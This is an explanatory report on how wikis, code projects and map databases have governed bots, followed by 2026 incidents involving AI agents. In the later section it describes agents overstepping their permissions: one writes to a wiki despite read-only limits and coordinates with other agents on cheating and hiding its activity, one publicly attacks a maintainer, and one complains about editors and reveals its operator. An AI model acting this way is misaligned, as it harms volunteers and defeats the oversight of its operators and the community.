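# AI agents that edit shared knowledge commons: encyclopedias, codebases and open data

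## What is a knowledge commons, and how does an automated edit enter it?

A knowledge commons is a shared body of text, code or data that anyone may use and that a community maintains under its own rules. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Others include open-source software projects and open datasets such as OpenStreetMap, a map of the world drawn by volunteers, and Wikidata, a database of facts used by Wikipedia and many other sites. All of them accept changes from strangers. For most of their history, these changes came from people and from some simple programs that people wrote for chores such as correcting misspellings. Some now come from AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as edits, with little or no human approval of each one.

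In *Knowledge Commons* (2018), the legal scholars Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg define a commons as the arrangement by which a community shares a resource and manages its own conduct, through custom as well as formal rules. *Digital commons* (Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder, 2020) likewise excludes resources that are open to everybody but have no shared management. So an edit can do harm by making an article or program worse, and also by wearing down the people and weakening the rules that keep it in order.

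### How a commons differs from a company's database

Unlike most companies that keep a database, the organisation that hosts Wikipedia does not own the contents, pay the people who update them or tell those people what may go in. Copyright law automatically gives the author of a text or program exclusive rights, and contributors to a commons give most of those rights away through an open licence. The licence lets everyone use, change and share the work, sometimes on condition that changed versions carry the same licence. Anyone can therefore copy all of Wikipedia into another product without asking permission.

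Volunteers do most of the work. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder draw on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler to explain how this can succeed on a large scale: people choose their own tasks, for many different reasons, and neither prices nor managers assign the work. However, many companies also contribute to open-source projects, and most large commons rely on a foundation for money, technology and legal matters. The foundation does not make the editorial decisions. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) describes how each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions decides for itself much of what may go in and what automated programs may do. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, mostly leaves these decisions to them.

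Economists usually worry that a commons will be overused, as when too many sheep ruin a pasture. An encyclopedia article doesn't wear out, however many people read it. For a digital commons, Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder instead identify the dangers as too few contributors and what they call pollution, such as vandalism or wrong facts in Wikipedia pages. Reviewers, who include volunteer editors, software maintainers and data curators, check changes to keep pollution out. When they check, and what they can do about a bad change, depends on how the change enters the commons.

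### A wiki edit

Suppose a town council renames Mill Road, and a resident wants to update the town's Wikipedia article. She opens the page, types the new name and saves, and readers see the change at once. On the vast majority of pages, she can do this without an account or an email address, according to *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022).

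Once an edit is live, it appears on Wikipedia's "recent changes" page, where volunteers look for mistakes and vandalism. The software keeps every earlier version of an article, so a volunteer who thinks the resident is wrong can revert her edit, which means restoring an earlier version. Reverting requires no more permission than editing.

*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long a rejected edit stays up. It studied newcomers to English Wikipedia who had asked a volunteer mentor a question. When other editors reverted one of these newcomers' article edits within 48 hours, the median delay was 105 minutes. This figure somewhat understates how long bad edits last, because it excludes those that editors caught after 48 hours or never caught.

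Some controls act before an edit is published. Edit filters check each incoming edit against simple rules and can block it, warn the editor or tag the edit for review. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers with extra powers, can also protect a page that has attracted disruptive edits. Under *full protection*, only administrators can edit the page. A milder setting, *pending changes*, lets anyone edit, but readers who are not logged in don't see changes by new and unregistered editors until a reviewer approves them (*Protection from Evil and Good*, 2023).

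German Wikipedia has held back every stranger's edit in this way since 2008, using a system called Flagged Revisions that eventually reached 25 language editions. In a 2022 study of 17 editions, Tran and colleagues found the system very effective at keeping low-quality edits out of sight. They found some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts, but no large loss of contributions overall. The trouble was that edits could wait a long time for review. In their 2024 study, the median waiting time for pages with edits still pending was 2 hours on German Wikipedia and 648 hours, or 27 days, on Ukrainian Wikipedia. An unreviewed edit also holds up any later edits made on top of it, so the version the public reads falls further behind. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing the system on new wikis in 2017. English Wikipedia still normally publishes edits before they are reviewed.

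### A pull request

Suppose the old street name also appears in the code of an open-source program that plans delivery routes. The project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files with their full history, on a hosting site such as GitHub. The resident cannot change that repository directly, so she makes her own copy (a fork), corrects the name there and opens a pull request. This is a proposed change that a maintainer must accept, or merge, before it takes effect.

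A contributor does not need permission to propose a change. GitHub says this arrangement is popular with open-source projects because it makes contributing easier for newcomers and lets people work without coordinating first. During review, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*, automated checks such as tests and security scans run against the change while collaborators discuss it line by line, and the contributor revises it in response. According to Morningstar Developments' *Pull requests documentation*, a copy of GitHub's index, anyone with push access (the right to write directly to the repository) can then merge the change, though administrators can first require approvals from a set number of people.

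A wiki edit that no one reviews therefore stands, while a pull request that no maintainer reviews never reaches the program's users. Even after a merge, many users get the new code only when the project issues its next release and they install it. A maintainer can revert a merged pull request, but copies already running on other people's machines keep the change until their owners update.

### A bulk import

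The council also publishes a file with the name of every street in the county, and someone wants to load all of it into OpenStreetMap. The project calls an import large-scale if it covers more than a few hundred nodes (the points from which contributors build the map) or an area as large as a country. Reviewers could not practically check every street, so they check the plan. Under OpenStreetMap's guidelines, the importer should discuss the import with the local community and on the project's forum, even if others have discussed a similar one before, and upload the data from a dedicated account. The importer must also report progress and announce when the import is finished. The data go in together, so people who use the live map data get thousands of changes that no reviewer has checked individually.

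Local mappers have the strongest claim to stop an import. Ramm (2012), in *Import guidelines proposal update*, a message to the project's mailing list, wrote that a local or national agreement would usually decide what data go in. This is more a custom than a technical barrier, and the sanction for ignoring it comes after the import. OpenStreetMap warns on its list of imports that other contributors might revert imports and automated edits that break the guidelines.

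Imports are also hard to undo. Once the new streets are in the map, other people start correcting and extending them, so reverting the whole import would discard their work too. A user named SOSM, advising a newcomer in a 2016 comment on OpenStreetMap's website, wrote that the project's history was "littered with failed imports", many of which nobody had cleaned up for years. That is only one contributor's impression, but it explains why the guidelines put so much emphasis on discussing imports first.

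### Bots, pasted text and agents

Software can take any of these routes, and it matters a good deal how much of the deciding the software does.

A bot is a program that makes edits automatically, following fixed rules or a narrow trained classifier. On Wikipedia, bots repair broken links and revert obvious vandalism. In software projects, they open a pull request when a library the project depends on has a new version. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) characterises such tools by their well-defined triggers, narrow scope and templated messages. The person or organisation that runs a bot and is responsible for it is its operator. Because the operator can say in advance what the bot will do, a community can approve or refuse it before it runs, and many Wikipedia editions require this. Reviewers then largely stop watching the bot's edits. According to Wikipedia's *Help:Recent changes*, the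 list of recent changes should hide most bot edits by default.

Pasting chatbot output into a wiki article differs from an automated edit because a person chooses the article, has the chance to read the text and submits it, even though a language model wrote the words. The wiki records it like any other edit by a human editor. The equivalent in programming is what *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) calls AI-assisted work, in which the developer states what she wants, reviews what the model produces and fits it into the project herself.

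An agent decides for itself which edits to make. Its operator might ask it to "bring this town's street names up to date" and leave it to find the pages, judge which ones are wrong, pick the sources and save the edits. The 2025 paper describes a similar division of work for coding agents, in which people set the goals and permissions and review the final result, while the agent plans the work, runs the tools and submits the pull request. As a result, according to the paper, the main risk shifts from invented code to unintended changes in the repository. A 2026 paper by the same researchers describes a case in which GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, did everything a human contributor would have done after picking up the task. It was assigned a reported problem, wrote a fix and opened a pull request with a full description. When a human reviewer asked for a change, it amended the code and replied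 to him.

In practice, assistants and agents are hard to tell apart because some products can work as either, depending on how many steps the user wants to approve.

The 2026 paper's dataset, AIDev, holds 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers, up to 1 August 2025. The researchers' first version, which stopped on 22 June 2025, held 456,535, so the total doubled in about forty days if they searched the same way both times. One developer in the first version had opened 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, compared with 176 of their own over three years.

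The headline number undercounts agents' pull requests. The researchers identified agents' work by its labels, such as a branch name or a line crediting the model as co-author, so they missed agents that left none. The count also includes nothing from the sixteen months since. But only 33,596 of the pull requests, under 4%, went to repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like). Many of the rest probably went to small projects that the agent's own operator controls, where there is no outside community to bother.

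### Whom the agent answers to

Much work on AI alignment is about whether a system does what its developer or user intends. An agent could do exactly that and still damage a commons. For example, the council's press officer might tell an agent to get the new street name adopted everywhere online. The agent edits the Wikipedia article, opens pull requests at a dozen route-planning projects and loads the county's file into OpenStreetMap. It has done what she asked, but the Wikipedia editors may have wanted an independent source, each of the dozen projects now has a proposal to check, and nobody consulted the local mappers about the import.

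The difficulty is smaller inside a company, because the firm that instructs the agent also owns the database and bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes. In a commons, the agent follows its operator's instructions, but its edits affect a community that never instructed it. The same is true of a bot, but its operator can tell the community what the bot is going to do. An agent's operator can tell them the goal and limits she has set, but she cannot list the edits because the agent has not chosen them yet.

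## How did communities govern editing bots before language models?

English Wikipedia adopted many of its bot rules in response to trouble with individual bots. In 2002 Derek Ramsey, an unemployed computer science graduate, noticed that the encyclopedia had few articles on American towns, although the US Census Bureau published most of the facts needed for them. He wrote a bot called rambot that put the figures for each place into a fixed text. According to *Automated Curation*, a chapter of *Textual Curation*, rambot finished 33,932 city articles in the week of 19 to 25 October 2002, and an encyclopedia of about 50,000 articles grew by some 60%.

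Some editors saw this as an abomination. reframe[Tech]'s *My Colleague the Robot* (2017), an article from a German blog on algorithms and society, describes the practical problems. Errors in the census data produced more than 2,000 defective articles, about 6% of the total, and people had to repair them. The list of recent changes filled up with rambot's edits, so editors could no longer see what anyone else was doing. Many wanted to stop using bots altogether, at least for a while. In the end the community kept rambot's articles and allowed bots that met strict requirements.

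### How a bot gets permission

By 2020 Wikipedia had 1,601 bots, which researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology sorted into nine roles, as the government technology magazine GCN (2020) reported. On English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group decides which bots may run. The group has existed in some form since 2004, according to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017). The paper describes a bot called Addbot, whose operator, Adam Shoreland, followed the approval procedure closely.

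Wikipedia articles used to carry hidden links to the same article in other languages. When Wikidata began storing these links centrally in 2013, the old ones became redundant, and Shoreland wanted Addbot to remove them.

The 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to run bots from separate accounts. The account's name must make clear that a program is editing, usually by ending in "Bot", and its user page must identify the operator. Having a separate account lets other editors list everything the bot has done, and lets an administrator block the bot without blocking its operator.

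Next, Shoreland had to describe the task. An operator must say precisely what the bot will do, how fast and how often, and show that it is harmless, useful and wanted by the community. He wrote that Addbot would look up each article on Wikidata, find the links stored there and remove them from the article. A description this exact lets other people look for mistakes before the bot runs.

The policy nearly always rules out unsupervised changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar. A bot told to replace "Mill Road" with the street's new name would also change the name in a quotation from 1890 and in an article about another town's Mill Road. The operator can get an exception by showing that the bot won't make such errors, or by persuading the community to accept some of them.

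Operators post the request on a public page, where anyone can comment. The policy encourages them to tell the editors whose articles the bot will affect, because agreements reached by a few people on a little-read page have often caused disputes once others heard of them. Shoreland filed his request on 14 February 2013, and the group approved it within two days. He also sought approval from Wikidata and other language editions.

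Before approving a bot, the group usually orders a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, and the group can extend the trial if it finds problems. The group sometimes skips the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks. A trial can expose faults that nobody could see from the bot's description. This matters because an approved bot normally gets a "bot flag", which hides its edits from the default list of recent changes.

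Approval covers only the task in the request. Removing the links was the 32nd task Shoreland had sought approval for under Addbot's account. Small fixes to the program need no new request, but a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles may not start removing deleted images. Without this rule, an operator could win trust with a harmless task and then use the account for something the group would have refused.

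The policy also limits speed. By custom, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, and less urgent work should go at a pace that lets people review it. The limit would not have stopped rambot, which averaged between three and four articles a minute over the week it ran. In 2002, a trial might have exposed the errors in the census data, and a bot flag would have kept the list of recent changes readable.

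Once the bot is running, its operator must answer questions about it promptly and repair any damage it causes. The group can withdraw approval from an operator who fails to do so. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, exceeds its approved task or has no approval. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot removed links that other bots had added, in 146,614 places, and nobody had to block it.

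### Disputes over approved bots

In May 2007 an editor called Durin proposed deleting the Bot Approvals Group's page, arguing that the group had become a "massive bureaucracy". The page was kept, and the group tried letting any experienced bot programmer join. The experiment ended after a self-nominated member rushed through approval of a bot that broke the bot policy, according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost.

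Even an approved bot that worked as intended could also cause an uproar. HagermanBot, which started in December 2006, added missing signatures to comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Wikipedia's guidelines already asked people to sign, and volunteers sometimes added signatures for those who forgot, but many editors resented the bot. In *The Lives of Bots*, Geiger (2011) attributes this to the change from occasional to universal enforcement. Volunteers had corrected only some unsigned comments, sometimes weeks later, whereas the bot corrected all of them immediately.

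Hagerman, the operator, ended the dispute by letting people turn the bot off for their own comments and later for particular pages. Other operators copied the feature. One administrator said that "bots ought to be better behaved than people". A trial can show whether a bot does what its operator promised, but people objected to what this bot was meant to do, and most of those affected had never seen the request.

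### Encyclopedias written mostly by bots

Approval is a weaker check in a community with few people to give or refuse it. Volapük, a constructed language from the nineteenth century, has perhaps 200 speakers by an optimistic estimate. Its Wikipedia grew from about 5,000 articles in June 2007 to more than 110,000 by November because an editor named Sérgio Meira ran a bot that inserted facts about towns into ready-made sentences. He hoped that doing "something a little crazy" would attract people to the language, and he said he got the idea from English Wikipedia's articles on American cities.

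Editors of other Wikipedias objected that he was sacrificing quality for quantity. In September 2007 one of them proposed closing the Volapük edition. That proposal failed in November, and a second one, to delete all the articles that bots had created, failed in January 2008. Another proposal that month, for a policy against the overuse of bots across all Wikipedias, had still not been agreed in 2014. By 2022, some fifteen years after bots created the articles in a few months, the Volapük edition had deleted most of them.

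Lsjbot worked on a far larger scale. Its operator, Sverker Johansson, used it to write short articles on subjects such as species, rivers and mountains for the Swedish Wikipedia and for editions in two Philippine languages, Cebuano and Waray. In 2014 it was producing up to 10,000 articles a day. By January 2019 it had created 9.5 million, about two-thirds of them in Cebuano, his wife's native language. A year later, it had made more than 24 million of the Cebuano edition's 29.5 million edits, and the ten most active editors there were all bots.

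Johansson defended the articles by arguing that human editors neglect many subjects because most of them are young white men who write about what interests them. His critics thought the articles contained too little to be worth having. The Swedish edition had enough editors for the argument to matter. Opinion there turned against mass creation, and Lsjbot stopped writing new articles. It also stopped in the Waray edition, where the editors could not agree. Geiger and Halfaker describe a global approval process, stricter than the local ones, for small editions that have no process of their own. But the global process gives outsiders a say, and it can't supply the local editors needed to maintain millions of articles.

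English Wikipedia now requires approval for any large-scale automated creation of articles. It has never set an exact number for "large-scale", but no one opposed a suggested threshold of 25 or 50 pages.

### How many honest edits may a bot revert?

ClueBot NG has reverted vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010. Its operators trained a neural network on past examples of vandalism to score how closely each new edit resembles them. The bot reverts edits that score above a threshold, often within seconds.

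Wherever the operators set the threshold, the bot will make mistakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 new edits are vandalism. With a high threshold, the bot might catch 200 of them and wrongly revert 10 honest edits. With a lower one, it might catch 300 and wrongly revert 25. For the extra 100 catches, 15 more honest edits would be reverted, three times as many per catch as at the high threshold. More training can improve both figures, but it can't determine how many honest contributors the community should be willing to rebuff for each vandal the bot stops, so the bot policy leaves the acceptable error rate to the community.

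Honest edits that get reverted often come from newcomers, some of whom don't come back. reframe[Tech]'s article reports research by Halfaker and Geiger, who found that the share of newcomers acting in good faith stayed constant over the years while the share of newcomers' edits that others reverted rose rapidly. They linked this to the loss of editors. Bots were only part of the cause, because people using semi-automatic tools made many of the reverts.

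German Wikipedia doesn't allow programs like ClueBot NG to revert people's edits on their own. Its editors use Huggle, a tool that picks out suspicious edits and lets a person decide whether to revert them. This may make little difference to newcomers, since Huggle users answered only 7% of the questions they received about their reverts.

### Did approved bots fight each other?

Bots approved separately might still work against each other. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) looked for such conflicts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. The study identified 1,549 bots and counted an edit as a revert if it restored an article to exactly the same text as an earlier version. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times.

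This comparison is misleading by itself because bots make far more edits than people do. As a share of all their edits, bots reverted each other much less than people did. Tsvetkova and colleagues also plotted a line for each pair of editors, which rose by one when the first reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first. Lines for two people usually moved in one direction, because one person kept reverting the other. Lines for two bots tended to zigzag, typically with about a month between reverts, and some went on for years. The researchers concluded that even simple, well-meant bots could end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their operators had no formal way to coordinate.

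The study drew wide press coverage about bots at war. Geiger and Halfaker, both longtime Wikipedia editors, thought the reverts were mostly routine maintenance, and they repeated the analysis on seven Wikipedia editions with data through 2016. They found 561,936 edits to articles in which one bot reverted another. They read a sample closely and sorted the rest by their edit summaries, the short notes bots leave to explain each change.

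One supposed fight was between two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot. An editor had renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around a dash. An older version of the title still redirected to the previous name, so Xqbot updated the redirect. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect to match. This counted as a revert because it restored the earlier text exactly, but both bots were running the same code and responding to name changes by editors who disagreed about the dash.

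Repairs like this and the upkeep of links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that real conflict accounted for at most 4% of the reverts, and probably about 0.5%.

Their reading is more convincing because they looked at what the edits did. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves noticed that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained language links, and they believed the conflict had ended once Wikidata took over that work. The replication's main weakness is that it relies on edit summaries, which can be wrong. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete references it was supposed to repair, while it still described the edits in its summaries as "rescuing" them. Another bot, AnomieBOT, kept putting the references back. The two reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times in four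 days on one article, before people complained and CyberBot II's operator fixed the bug.

Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, though not always quickly. Mathbot and FrescoBot made conflicting edits to how links were written for two and a half years before anyone noticed, but the edits made no difference to readers.

### Maps and databases

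Wikidata's procedure resembles English Wikipedia's. An operator requests permission for a task, makes test edits for others to inspect, and receives a bot flag if the request succeeds. Approval on one project doesn't carry over to the other, so Shoreland had to request it on both.

OpenStreetMap relies on consultation instead of a licensing committee. Its code of conduct for automated edits covers changes made without looking at each object, such as a search-and-replace across a whole country. Mappers must first consult the people whose area the edit affects, as they must for imports. Others may undo an edit that skipped this step, even if the new data are correct. Consultation suits a map because expanding every "St" to "Street" may be right in one country and wrong in another, and local mappers are most likely to know.

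### Bots that propose code

Software projects have needed a permission procedure less, because a bot's pull request changes nothing until a maintainer merges it. The most common bots propose library updates. A maintainer has usually turned the bot on for her own repository and chosen how often it checks for new versions and how many pull requests it may have open at once. She knows what each pull request will contain, and the project's tests show whether the new version breaks anything. She can turn the bot off if it becomes a nuisance.

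Repairnator, a bot from a research project in France and Sweden, sent proposed fixes to projects that hadn't asked for them. It watched for open-source programs that had just failed their automatic tests, reproduced each failure and ran several repair tools to look for a change that would make the tests pass. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018) reports that the bot studied 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects and produced patches for only 15 bugs.

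Monperrus, Urli and colleagues wanted to know whether maintainers would accept a machine's patch on its merits. They expected prejudice against bots, so they submitted patches from their bot, Repairnator, under the name of an invented junior developer, Luc Esape, who had a GitHub account and a profile picture. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (2019) describes the first success, on 12 January 2018. A program failed its tests shortly after 12:28 pm. Repairnator detected the failure at 1:08 and produced a patch ten minutes later. A member of the team checked the patch, and at 2:10 the maintainer merged it with the comment "Thanks for the patch!"

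Between January and June 2018, Repairnator drafted 102 patches. The team sent 12 of them to maintainers, who merged five. Some of the other seven got no answer. On the rest, maintainers asked for further changes, which the bot couldn't make.

The experiment showed that a program could sometimes fix a bug before a person did, and well enough to satisfy the maintainer, but not that the disguise was necessary. Monperrus and colleagues report no comparison with patches sent openly under a bot's name, and the study they cite on prejudice against bots looked at question-and-answer websites. The maintainers didn't know they were part of an experiment, so they couldn't decide whether they wanted machine-made patches. The researchers did have a person check each patch before sending it, which saved the maintainers a good deal of work, and they later revealed who Luc was.

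### What these rules take for granted

Wikipedia's policy treats speed as a sign of automation. Even a person who uses a script to edit very fast may need the same approval as a bot. But an AI agent can edit slowly. It could save three edits an hour, each on a different subject, and look like a keen volunteer. A hundred agents with different operators could each do the same without any of them approaching twenty edits a minute.

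Approval also depends on the task staying the same. Fifty good trial edits by a simple bot are strong evidence about its next fifty thousand, because the same few lines of code produce them all. But an agent that has updated fifty street names correctly may next find two sources that disagree, or decide that the article's history section needs rewriting. Much of what people would want an agent to do, such as correcting prose, is context-dependent work that the policy doesn't let a bot do unsupervised.

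Finally, bots are easy to recognise. Most run from labelled accounts, and their edit summaries are so repetitive that Geiger and Halfaker could classify nearly all the reverts with about sixty text patterns, whereas an agent can write a new summary for every edit. Repairnator's team had to invent the persona Luc Esape themselves, and the account did not reply when a maintainer asked for changes. An agent can write its own profile and answer the reviewer.

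One rule in the bot policy works without a label, but only once someone notices the errors. If an editor's changes keep causing errors that an attentive person would not make, the editor must stop or risk a block, whether the changes come from a bot, a script or a careless human.

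## What happened when agents edited without permission?

In early 2026, a program called OpenClaw made it much easier to run an agent around the clock. It gives a language model its own accounts and tools, runs it at set times and stores the agent's instructions and memory in text files, which the agent can rewrite. Within weeks, two people had used it to send agents to improve a commons. By June, agents that a large AI company was apparently testing were filling an old German wiki with notes unrelated to its subject.

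### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

Matplotlib is an open-source Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, had found a small way to make it faster. He could have made the change himself in less time than he spent describing the problem, outlining a solution and measuring the gain. He wrote it up for others because matplotlib reserves some easy tasks, labeled "Good first issue", for people new to programming. Maintainers coach them through a first contribution.

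A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which signed itself MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request with the change, and Shambaugh closed it. He gives two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog. The first is that matplotlib requires a person to take part in work on new code, to save its volunteers' time. The second is that coaching is wasted on an agent that won't stay to become a member of the community.

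On 11 February, the agent answered with a link to its blog, where it had published an attack of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh, with his name in the title. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote under the closed pull request. "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent had researched Shambaugh for the post and got some details wrong. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online and went on opening pull requests at other projects. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to withdraw its article because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

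After more discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that he could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on those grounds from the start. But the maintainers had to examine the proposal further to find this out, and their policy is meant to spare them that kind of work.

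With its pull request closed, the agent never changed matplotlib's code. Its blog post put pressure on the maintainer instead.

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its job was to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. It also had to choose the projects, answer comments and keep a blog, so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages from it. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". After people criticised the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally.

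The operator also shared the file that described the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to attack anyone. The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not backing down was added. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went quiet.

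Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the account's GitHub activity, which he plotted with a reader's help. The account worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It opened the pull request and published the attack within the first eight hours.

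That record makes it very unlikely that a person did everything by hand, but the operator could still have typed one angry sentence in the seventh hour. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short post that borrows Shambaugh's title, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that an operator could also very easily prompt it to. Nobody outside has seen the messages between the operator and the agent. The operator's denial is anonymous and self-serving. As Shambaugh printed it, one line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but that line stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

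Some circumstances favour the operator's story. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would have had little reason to arrange. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the blog. Still, Shambaugh's 5% is better supported than his split between the other two possibilities. Even by the operator's account, a person had decided that the agent should answer critics in public without anyone reading its replies first.

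### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

The second OpenClaw user was Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial software company. He thought Wikipedia lacked some important material and that his agent could "probably do a decent job of adding it", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. It edited English Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist, covering AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created the articles "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". Jacobs didn't review the edits before the agent saved them.

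On 6 March, volunteers who check new Wikipedia articles noticed that an agent's writing looked machine-made. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, the agent soon replied that it was an AI agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. It also added a notice saying so to its user page without being asked, but only after the volunteers had caught it.

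One editor then posted a string of characters known to make Claude stop responding, and the account stopped posting. The administrator Chaotic Enby blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

A few days later, the same administrator asked on the account's talk page what the account had been for. Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, and the agent answered at length and named its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, but editors had no precedent for an agent revealing its operator's identity.

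An editor posted the string again, this time without effect. He searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent, meanwhile, posted a complaint about him on its talk page. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, because he had called it a "clanker" (an insult for robots), and its rules on harassment, because of the string. It also described the requests for its operator's identity as a personal attack. Because of the block, it could not file the complaint on the noticeboard where editors report each other, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

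On 12 March, the agent published its own account on a blog (TomWikiAssist, 2026). *The Interrogation* calls the block "fair" because the agent had not applied for approval, but objects to the questions that followed. It leaves out the conduct complaint.

The administrator blocked the agent by 12 March at the latest, under Wikipedia's long-standing rule that bots need approval. Several news reports misstate this reason. On 20 March, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that bars editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions. Gizmodo judges the agent by this guideline before explaining that the block came first. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* says that Wikipedia banned the account for breaking its standards on verifiability and neutrality. The new articles also broke an existing rule against using AI to write articles from scratch, according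 to The Wikipedian, but that wasn't the stated reason for the block.

The case therefore provides little evidence of whether the agent's edits were good. The agent maintained that its edits cited verifiable sources and complained that editors hardly discussed the edits themselves. The Wikipedian judged the "Long Bets" article a competent summary that might pass a casual check but not an expert's. Editors have since replaced the article with a redirect to another page.

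How much the agent did by itself is also uncertain. The agent wrote that Jacobs set a general direction and that it chose the articles. Jacobs's account of his instructions agrees, and it is better evidence than the agent's because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of its choices whether or not the explanation is true. On the protests, Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. Tom's Guide concluded that a human had directed the protests, but that goes further than Jacobs's statement, and none of the reports says he suggested the complaint on the talk page. He called the ban an overreaction, and in an interview listed in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) he said he was surprised how upset some people got.

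Some editors wondered whether the whole thing was a hoax. One replied that they would treat a person pretending to be an agent the same as a real one. That is right when deciding on a block, because either way someone was running what claimed to be a bot without approval. Whether it was a hoax matters more to anyone who wants to know how such agents behave unsupervised.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been adding machine-written text to a wide range of articles. It did not explain what it was and ignored warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The account became inactive after editors reported it, and an administrator blocked it. Nobody has publicly identified its operator or shown that it was an agent. A person pasting chatbot text into Wikipedia through the same kind of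 connection would have left similar traces.

### DseWiki and its moderator

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, is about 25 years old and received only about 20 edits in the decade before 2026. On 2 June its volunteer moderator noticed what looked like spam. Two weeks later, thousands of new edits were arriving each week, according to Business Today (2026).

The moderator deleted the pages one by one every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours in all. For several days in June, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while about 400 new ones appeared.

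On 19 June, one of the visitors responded to the deletions by posting that the clean-up seemed to be moving through the wiki alphabetically. The post named a backup page, beginning with "ZZZ", in case the current one was deleted. The edits stopped on 22 June, but the moderator needed until late July to clear what was left.

The moderator had been deleting messages between AI agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter of 4 September, described the findings of a group of researchers that included Cormac Slade Byrd and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. The researchers found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents, and they rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history.

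The agents were looking up obscure facts, such as construction wages, for timed research tasks. They were meant only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it. According to tbreak (2026), they first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June they began addressing one another, sharing answers and advice on cheating, getting round restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

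Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports about 18,000 posts, nearly 17,000 of which the researchers identified as edits by agents. The higher figure would mean that DseWiki received more than 800 times as many edits in a month as in the previous ten years.

About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name on a wiki. The server logs were better evidence. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, though so do many other companies. The researchers also found visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the editing stopped abruptly after such visits, which the researchers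 took to mean that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down.

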